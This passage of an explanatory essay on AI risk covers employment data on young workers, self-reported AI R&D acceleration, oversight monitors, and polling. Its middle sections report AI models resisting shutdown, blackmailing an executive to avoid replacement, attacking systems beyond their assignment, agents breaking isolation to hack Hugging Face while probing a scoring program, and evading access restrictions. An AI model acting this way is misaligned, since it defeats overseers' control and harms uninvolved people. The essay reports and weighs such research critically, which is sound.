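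Spreading ownership would give people an income that doesn't depend on wages. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveys proposals including sovereign wealth funds and taxes that would give the public a stake in AI companies. One obstacle is that the capital earning the profits can be located abroad, as *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) points out. Another is that ownership doesn't guarantee control. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its head start. Christiano imagines shareholders whose AI advisers deceive them about what their money achieves. Still, as long as courts kept enforcing property rights, people would depend less on each new government if they held shares than if they received benefits.

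The hardest claim to support is that the loss of control would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose every realistic means of restoring their influence, so depending on AI is not enough. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes an automated system that sent debt notices to welfare recipients and left them to prove the notices wrong. The system shielded ministers from complaints that would have overwhelmed human officials, so the policy continued long after it should have stopped. The scale of the injustice eventually forced a Royal Commission, which was possible only because people outside the system still had the power to investigate it.

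## What employment data show so far

The arguments about disempowerment mostly assume that AI will eventually do nearly all paid work. People who expect this often cite a 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University that 47% of US jobs were at high risk from computers.

### The 47% estimate

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne used a US government database of the skills and tasks in 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could do the whole job in 70 of these occupations. They then trained a statistical model to predict those judgements from nine features of each job, such as how much persuasion, originality or finger dexterity it required, and used it to score all 702 occupations. Those with a score above 0.7 employed 47% of US workers.

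The score is roughly the chance that the experts would have called an occupation automatable. It leaves out what the machines would cost, whether the law would allow them and what new work might appear. Some of the results were odd, such as a 98% risk for fashion models. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs computers would actually replace. But they also wrote that the high-risk jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", and many headlines turned this into a forecast that half of all jobs would disappear.

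In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated Frey and Osborne's analysis for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using individual workers' accounts of their daily tasks. They estimated a lower share of US jobs that could be automated, 9%, because many people in "automatable" occupations spend part of their time on tasks computers couldn't do. US employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and about 159 million in 2025. That growth is stronger evidence against the headlines about job loss than against Frey and Osborne, who had only described what might become technically possible.

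### The 19% gap among young workers

Researchers still score occupations, but they now usually call the result "AI exposure" and compare it with actual changes in employment. A high score means that AI could do or speed up many of the tasks in a job, which could help or hurt the worker. An accountant who finishes her work in half the time might lose her job or take on twice as many clients.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, applied such scores to records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two fifths of occupations has fallen by about 11% since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while employment in the other three fifths has grown by about 10%. Employment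 in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, a gap that was 15% in July 2025.

Total employment among young people at these firms fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in more exposed ones. The 19% figure therefore does not mean that AI has put that share of young people out of work. Employment across all ages rose by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Older workers in exposed jobs show no comparable gap, and base pay has changed little.

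Data on how people use Anthropic's Claude give the most direct sign that AI is involved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers' employment has fallen in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but they find no such pattern where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

They also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms that ADP has covered since 2018, and checked whether other differences between the occupations could explain the gap:

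| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

The last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. How to interpret this depends on why adjusting for education lowers the estimates. If the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, education is a rival explanation and the lower figures are better estimates. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for.

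The gap is also much larger in ADP's records than in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the payroll data and 2 points in the survey, and the 2-point gap is within the survey's margin of error. Figures from the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly for education, health and public administration. ADP's clients are larger than the average US firm, so the 19% shouldn't be applied to the whole country.

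*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, provides some support from government records. Hiring of young workers in industries exposed to AI fell abruptly relative to hiring of older workers when ChatGPT came out, although some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

### Fewer hires rather than more dismissals

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people. Departures have fallen since 2022, and among young workers they have fallen at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed.

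Suppose an accounting firm has 100 junior employees. Each year 30% of them leave, and the firm normally hires 30 replacements. If it cuts hiring to 20 a year, it will have 90 juniors after one year, 83 after two and 78 after three, without dismissing anyone. The people it didn't hire won't appear in any count of layoffs. They may never find out that the jobs existed, let alone whether AI was the reason they didn't get one.

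The example also shows that a gap can keep growing for years after a single lasting cut in hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap widened through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. This is a good argument against interest rates as the cause, since hiring should have recovered when they fell. It is a weaker argument against causes that began around 2022 and persisted, such as remote work.

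### Remote work and the problem of timing

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that researchers have been too quick to blame AI for the fall in the junior share of new hires. It covers 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Jobs that AI could help with are often ones people can do from home, so a study that looks only at AI may pick up the effect of remote work. Considered separately, a large difference (two standard deviations) in exposure to either AI or remote work predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When both are included in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remains, while that of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

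Remote work could hurt beginners because they are harder to train and supervise from a distance. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York concludes that remote work has contributed meaningfully to young graduates' difficulties.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce Lambert and Schindler's method with ADP's records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They suspect the disagreement comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements and classify people as junior by their role, whereas the ADP analysis classifies them by age. Neither method can fully separate the two causes, because they affect so many of the same jobs.

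According to Fortune (2026), the economist Torsten Slok dates the split between young graduates' unemployment and everyone else's to around April 2022. That is about six months before ChatGPT was released, which makes AI less likely to have started the split. The US Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, and Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, favour higher rates as the explanation. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be less exposed to AI.

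Few firms were using AI at the time. Employ America, a research group, notes that 3.7% of firms said they used it when the Census Bureau first asked in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey in September 2023. The bureau changed the question in November 2025, so later figures aren't directly comparable. The share of firms using AI also counts every firm equally, whatever its size, and can miss employees who use AI without telling their employer. In surveys of workers, close to half say they use it. Even so, AI can hardly have caused much of a decline that began before most firms had tried it.

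AI could still have made the decline worse. In his newsletter post *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming suggests that remote work split junior jobs into separate, routine tasks that people could do through a computer. Such tasks are also easier to give to an AI. If he is right, remote work and AI may not be competing explanations, at least for the last few years.

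### Why graduate unemployment hasn't jumped

If AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment rate should have risen. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked for a rise using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. They chose June, July and August 2026 because graduates' unemployment is usually highest in summer and AI had become common at work by then.

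Fairlie and Wu found no spike in young graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. When they included people who want a job but don't count as unemployed, often because they have stopped looking, graduates' unemployment was nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They did find some evidence linking unemployment to remote work.

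Unemployment among recent graduates is still high. In June 2026, Fortune reported a rate of 5.6% for recent graduates and 4.2% for all workers, the latter being the highest in four years. But the graduates' rate was about the same as a year earlier. EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, although those without are much less likely to have jobs exposed to AI.

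These results are compatible with the 19% gap. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed, and the growth in less exposed jobs suggests that some young people have made this kind of move. Dominski and Lee (2025) note in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* that the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. Someone who has never worked as a programmer therefore can't appear in it as an unemployed programmer. The survey's sample is also too small to measure small groups precisely, such as 23-year-olds in a single occupation. Fairlie and Wu's study is good evidence against a sudden surge in graduate unemployment, but it could miss a gradual decline in the quality of first jobs.

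Evidence from other countries is just as mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a Swedish study that found a decline among young workers in exposed jobs and a German study that found no significant effect after accounting for remote work and the recession. An International Monetary Fund study of 110 economies found that advertisements for exposed jobs had fallen relative to those for other jobs, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones.

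### Layoffs that firms blame on AI

The recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. In 2025, employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of roughly 1.2 million announced cuts. For comparison, US employers lay off or discharge around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month.

The count could be too high or too low. A company whose sales are falling may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient, while one that is replacing people may want to avoid bad publicity. The count also misses firms that stop hiring, because they have nothing to announce.

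Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. Among firms whose revenue was falling and expected to keep falling, 42% said AI would reduce their hiring of beginners over the next two years, compared with 28.5% of firms whose revenue was neither steadily rising nor steadily falling. Struggling firms may be keener to save money with AI, but the gap also gives some reason to suspect that their managers are blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

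In an experiment within the same survey, Rost and Stephany asked some managers to imagine needing help with standardised tasks, such as data maintenance, and others to imagine needing help with tasks requiring judgement, such as individual recommendations. Managers who read about the tasks requiring judgement were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by about half a point on a five-point scale. The case was imaginary, but their answers fit the evidence from Claude that the kind of task matters. They also suggest a later problem, because beginners have usually learned judgement by doing the simple tasks first.

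### Which assumptions the data support

People who fear job loss assume that employers will sometimes prefer AI to a person. The data moderately support this for beginners in some office jobs, although nobody has yet separated AI's share of the decline in their employment from that of remote work and changes in education. People who fear job loss also assume that AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates, and total employment shows no sign of that so far.

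This is only mildly reassuring. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation, so today's figures could make AI's effect look worse than it will turn out to be. In Korinek and Suh's model, however, wages rise until shortly before they collapse, so early figures could look too good. Employment data from the first few years can't show which is the better guide.

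We also can't tell from these data whether people will keep control of AI. If AI replaced some of a firm's junior programmers, the payroll records would look the same whether the AI was obedient or was deceiving its operators. Neither low unemployment nor a wave of layoffs would therefore be evidence of whether AI is safe. Gradual disempowerment is a partial exception because it starts with companies no longer needing people, but so far, at most, some companies have begun to need fewer beginners.

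## What tests and incidents show about self-improvement and control

The evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development, and whether people could stop it if they wanted to, comes not from payroll records but from AI companies' internal records, laboratory tests, and a few incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had asked for. Outsiders can rarely check the internal records, so most figures on how AI research is changing come from the companies that sell the AI.

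### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before the programming tool Claude Code was previewed in February 2025. It also reports that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

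Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about research output. Programming is only part of a researcher's job, and people may use more code than they need when writing it takes almost no effort. Even so, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. That is a major condition, and some of his colleagues disagree with both his assumptions and his conclusion.

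In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level at which Claude "leads", it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

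Claude can "lead" a task in Anthropic's sense without choosing the problem or having the final say. If an engineer asks Claude to find out why a model is training slowly and fix the problem, Claude has led the task if it does most of the work and the engineer checks it, even though the engineer can reject the solution. The 26% is also self-reported. Anthropic had its own models rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages, and according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI.

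OpenAI describes a similar change in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its human research staff. In May, the agents' total was still lower than the humans'.

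OpenAI set this goal, chose the measurements and judged the result itself. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent might spend a day on something a person would finish in an hour.

OpenAI's less flattering figures are easier to trust. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than before, but they also had much more computing power, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

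### Running experiments and choosing them

Anthropic's tests suggest that AI is much better at reaching a goal someone else has set than at choosing one. Each time the company releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These gains depend on how inefficient the original code was, so a real training run is unlikely to speed up 52-fold.

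In a more open-ended project, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents research whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the performance of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using roughly $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

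Anthropic also tested its models' research judgement. From its researchers' real sessions with Claude, it picked 129 moments when the human had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%. But choosing moments when the human had done badly favoured the models. In 127 other moments when the human had made a good choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. The models are improving at this, but they are still a long way from replacing a researcher who is making good decisions.

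Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both resulting papers. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers are a tiny sample, and researchers may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly. Still, this test is more demanding than asking for faster code, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI judged the results.

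### What a task horizon measures

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task at which an AI model succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours, although the model may finish much sooner.

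Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Anthropic says horizons now double roughly every four months, whereas they used to double every seven.

A 50% success rate is too low for most unsupervised work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model's horizon fell from 4 hours 49 minutes to 27 minutes when METR raised the required success rate from 50% to 80%. If a research project has ten steps that must all work, a model that succeeds at each step half the time would finish the project about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step, it would finish about once in nine attempts. People can rescue many of the failed attempts by catching errors between steps, which helps explain why AI can be a very useful assistant well before it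 can do research alone.

The measurements also become less certain as horizons get longer, because METR has few tasks that take people many hours. Its range for Opus 4.5 extended beyond 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from too little data. In January 2026, it used an expanded set of tasks and raised its central estimate for the same model to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. For Mythos Preview, it gave only a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, because it considers anything longer unreliable with its present tasks. The trend was clear until early 2026, but this test can't show whether progress has sped up since.

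### Has progress doubled its pace?

Anthropic's account of its pace has changed over the year. In February 2026 it argued that the risk from automated AI research was very low because Claude couldn't easily replace even the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) found the case inadequately supported, partly because the survey was small and partly because AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced anyone.

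The risk report that Anthropic published in August described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It later said that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

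METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It estimated in November that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave those ratings little weight, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because employees had answered informal Slack polls with little thought and because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a lower estimate that METR obtained when it included other developers' models.

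These multiples are easy to confuse because they measure different things:

| What has sped up | By how much | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer, from 2024 to mid-2026 | 8 times | Anthropic (self-reported) |
| Research staff's output with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4 times | Anthropic's poll of 130 employees (self-reported) |
| Staff's output with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times | Informal polls at Anthropic (self-reported) |
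| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (range 1.5 to 2.8) | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| The same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | METR |

The largest figures measure individual employees' output, while the smallest measure improvement in the models, which matters most for an intelligence explosion. Even the benchmark figures could mislead, because they come from tasks whose answers are easy to check and because progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. METR also found that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. But the figures could understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

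METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at only about 1.2 times its old pace without that assistance.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that few outsiders can check this reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is a good one if the acceleration is dangerous, but withholding the details means the public has to trust METR. METR takes no payment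 from AI companies but accepts free use of their models.

### A faster pace is not yet a feedback loop

A company that gives all its researchers a good AI assistant might double its pace of research once and then continue at the new speed. Cunningham and colleagues' model shows that progress keeps accelerating by itself only if each improvement speeds up the next enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. A single estimate of a doubled pace can't establish that. We would need to see the pace keep rising as the AI models improved, without a matching rise in staff or computing power.

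Some writers already see the start of such a rise. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a "naive extrapolation" of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Informed people who are surprised by the pace of progress have reason to take the fast forecasts more seriously.

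But extrapolating the trend assumes that nothing will change it. METR saw no evidence that a serious shortage of ideas, computing power or data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but it said that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of these bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Ramez Naam, whose point about chip factories Pinker had used against the fear of a sudden takeover, argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that progress will be slower, and reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Anthropic has already found that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

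There is now strong evidence that AI does a large share of the work in AI research, moderate evidence that this has accelerated progress at one company, and weak evidence for a self-sustaining loop.

### Models that disobey in the laboratory

Researchers have studied separately whether the models do as they are told, which none of these measurements covers. They often put a model in a situation where obeying would stop it from finishing its task.

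In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of the non-profit Palisade Research gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. In an early version of the test, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, although its instructions were to allow it. In later versions, some models interfered in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

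Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade's researchers agree that wording makes a large difference, but some models in their tests still interfered after clearer instructions.

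On either account, the models need not have feared death. A model that keeps its computer running to finish some sums behaves like the battery system that disables its off switch. If obedience depends on careful wording, that also matters in practice, since people in a hurry often give conflicting instructions.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers by giving them control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not end it. Anthropic said it knew of no case in which a model had done this in real use.

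Critics call such scenarios contrived. The test put the secret and the threat in the same inbox and left the model few other ways to protect itself, so blackmail was the obvious next step in the story. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, compares this kind of research to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Enthusiastic researchers then relied on striking anecdotes, ran too few controlled comparisons and read human meanings into what the apes did. Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in studies of AI "scheming".

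A model might also behave badly because it recognises a scenario as fiction and plays the role it has been given. Anthropic checked this by sorting runs according to what Claude Opus 4 wrote about its situation. The model blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. Role-playing would predict the opposite, although what a model writes is not a reliable guide to what caused its behaviour. The results also raise the possibility that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, which would be a problem for testers.

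The critics are right that these percentages don't measure how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. The tests do show that models trained to be helpful can act against their instructions when those instructions conflict with a goal. A more natural test would help to show how often this happens in ordinary work.

In September 2026, the institute where Summerfield's team works reported a somewhat more natural test, in which no executive threatened to replace the models. The institute gave an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a hacking exercise in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, by tampering with software those targets depended on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier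 OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs. The more capable model exceeded its instructions more often, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and the public version would have had the safeguards on.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, about a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills.

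METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents had taken part in the test, and they should have been isolated. Instead they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

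METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, more than to steal the answers. METR inferred this from what the agents did and wrote, and their written reasoning may not fully reflect why they acted. But the conclusion fits the simpler laboratory cases, in which a system trained to score well pursues the score in a way its developers never intended. The agent that ran past its coin had the same basic fault but could do far less damage.

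Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Because these were tests of hacking, the breaches are weaker evidence of disobedience than the attack on Hugging Face, but they show that a mistake in setting up a test can harm people unconnected to it. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI paused training in response to both this incident and the summer's attack.

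The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated and broke out of the limits people had set, which could easily look like the start of an uprising from *The Terminator*. But they had no bodies, and nobody has shown that they were hostile to Hugging Face or to humans in general. They also had not redesigned themselves or built a successor. OpenAI was able to shut systems down and regain control, so the incident was not a complete loss of control.

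The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for two parts of the worry about self-improving AI: that systems may pursue something other than what their developers intended, and that people may not notice in time. It doesn't show that AI progress will accelerate, and it should disturb people who think an intelligence explosion is impossible as much as those who expect one soon.

### Watching 30,000 agents

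Automated research will make such failures harder to catch if agents do more work than people can check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking both the share of research that AI does and the oversight of agents. The company has published its first figures, which are again self-reported.

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it went ahead, usually within seconds. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. These counts don't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed or how many of the blocked ones were harmless.

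A second system reviews transcripts of the agents' work afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops slowly or across several agents. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts, or one to two in every thousand, for further automated review, and sends about 50 of the most serious cases to people. These figures imply that it reviews 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and sends people roughly one in every one to two million.

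No company could hire enough people to read them all, and a monitor that picks the right 50 might be better than a tired employee who skims thousands. But AI then decides what humans see. Anthropic reports that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D in a sample week in July went to safety work. It calls this estimate conservative, and some safety research needs people more than computing power.

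## What the public and experts say they fear

In polls about AI, job loss usually ranks as a bigger worry than AI acting on its own. The size of the gap depends so much on the question asked that someone could use reputable polls to portray the same public as either terrified of rogue AI or almost indifferent to it.

### Job loss and its rivals

The AI company Anthropic (2026) commissioned the largest recent survey, in which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents picked the harms that concerned them personally from a list of 20 and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Of those surveyed, 64% were at least "somewhat worried" about job loss, 56% about "cognitive dependency", in which people rely on AI until they can't think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. A rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27%,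 according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*.

Job loss was the most common fear in every state, and among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%). The share who worried about it was nearly ten points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among people with no more than a high school education, which fits with today's AI mostly doing office work. Yet people who used AI at work every day were less likely to worry (54%) than people who didn't use it at all (70%). Anthropic suggests that experience may teach people useful skills or show them what AI can't do. People who fear AI may also avoid it, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

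Other lists rank job loss lower. The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in the US and Europe in June 2025. Its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports that 57% were concerned about mass unemployment and 60% about AI replacing human relationships. In Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), job displacement is voters' second biggest worry, just behind whether they can trust the models they use. Job loss came third among the answers quoted in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with 21% of people calling it their biggest concern, behind higher electricity costs (29%) and blackouts (24%).

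Job loss ranks high on all these lists, but whether it ranks first depends partly on which other fears the pollster included. Open questions avoid this problem. In a June 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, people who rated AI's risks to society as high explained why in their own words. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that their most common answer was the weakening of human skills and connections, rather than unemployment or rogue machines.

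### Why concern about control ranges from 9% to 85%

Ten months after Anthropic's survey, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

Some of the difference between 27% and 73% may reflect a real change in opinion, since by late September Americans had heard about the attack on Hugging Face and several warnings about rogue agents. But the questions also differed. Anthropic's respondents could skip rogue AI in a long list, while Quinnipiac asked about survival directly. Quinnipiac's wording, "could potentially threaten," also covers unlikely outcomes, so someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred can reasonably be somewhat concerned.

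The polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 US adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025 how concerned they were about various issues with AI. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% were concerned about "loss of human oversight in AI use", and its *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% of the same sample were concerned about "AI dominating humans". The first phrase could describe a bank that lets software refuse loans without anyone checking, while the second sounds more like science fiction. If we count only people who were very or extremely concerned, the figures fall to 58% and 41%.

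An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked what the US government's priorities on AI should be. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

People answer very differently when nobody mentions AI first. In a British survey that asked people to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, about 9% named AI, far fewer than named climate change (58%), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) or pandemics (37%).

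| Poll | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| British survey, no prompting | People who named AI among three likely causes of extinction | 9% |
| Anthropic | Worry about rogue AI destroying civilisation, on a list of 20 harms | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | People more concerned about autonomous AI agents than about people using AI to do harm | 33% |
| Verasight | Concern about AI dominating humans | 69% |
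| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| AP-NORC | High importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% |
| Verasight | Concern about loss of human oversight | 85% |

Unprompted answers better indicate what is already on people's minds, and therefore what might change their vote. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in Seismic's survey ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Prompted answers show what people think once somebody raises the subject, and neither kind of answer measures the "true" level of fear.

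### Worry is not a forecast

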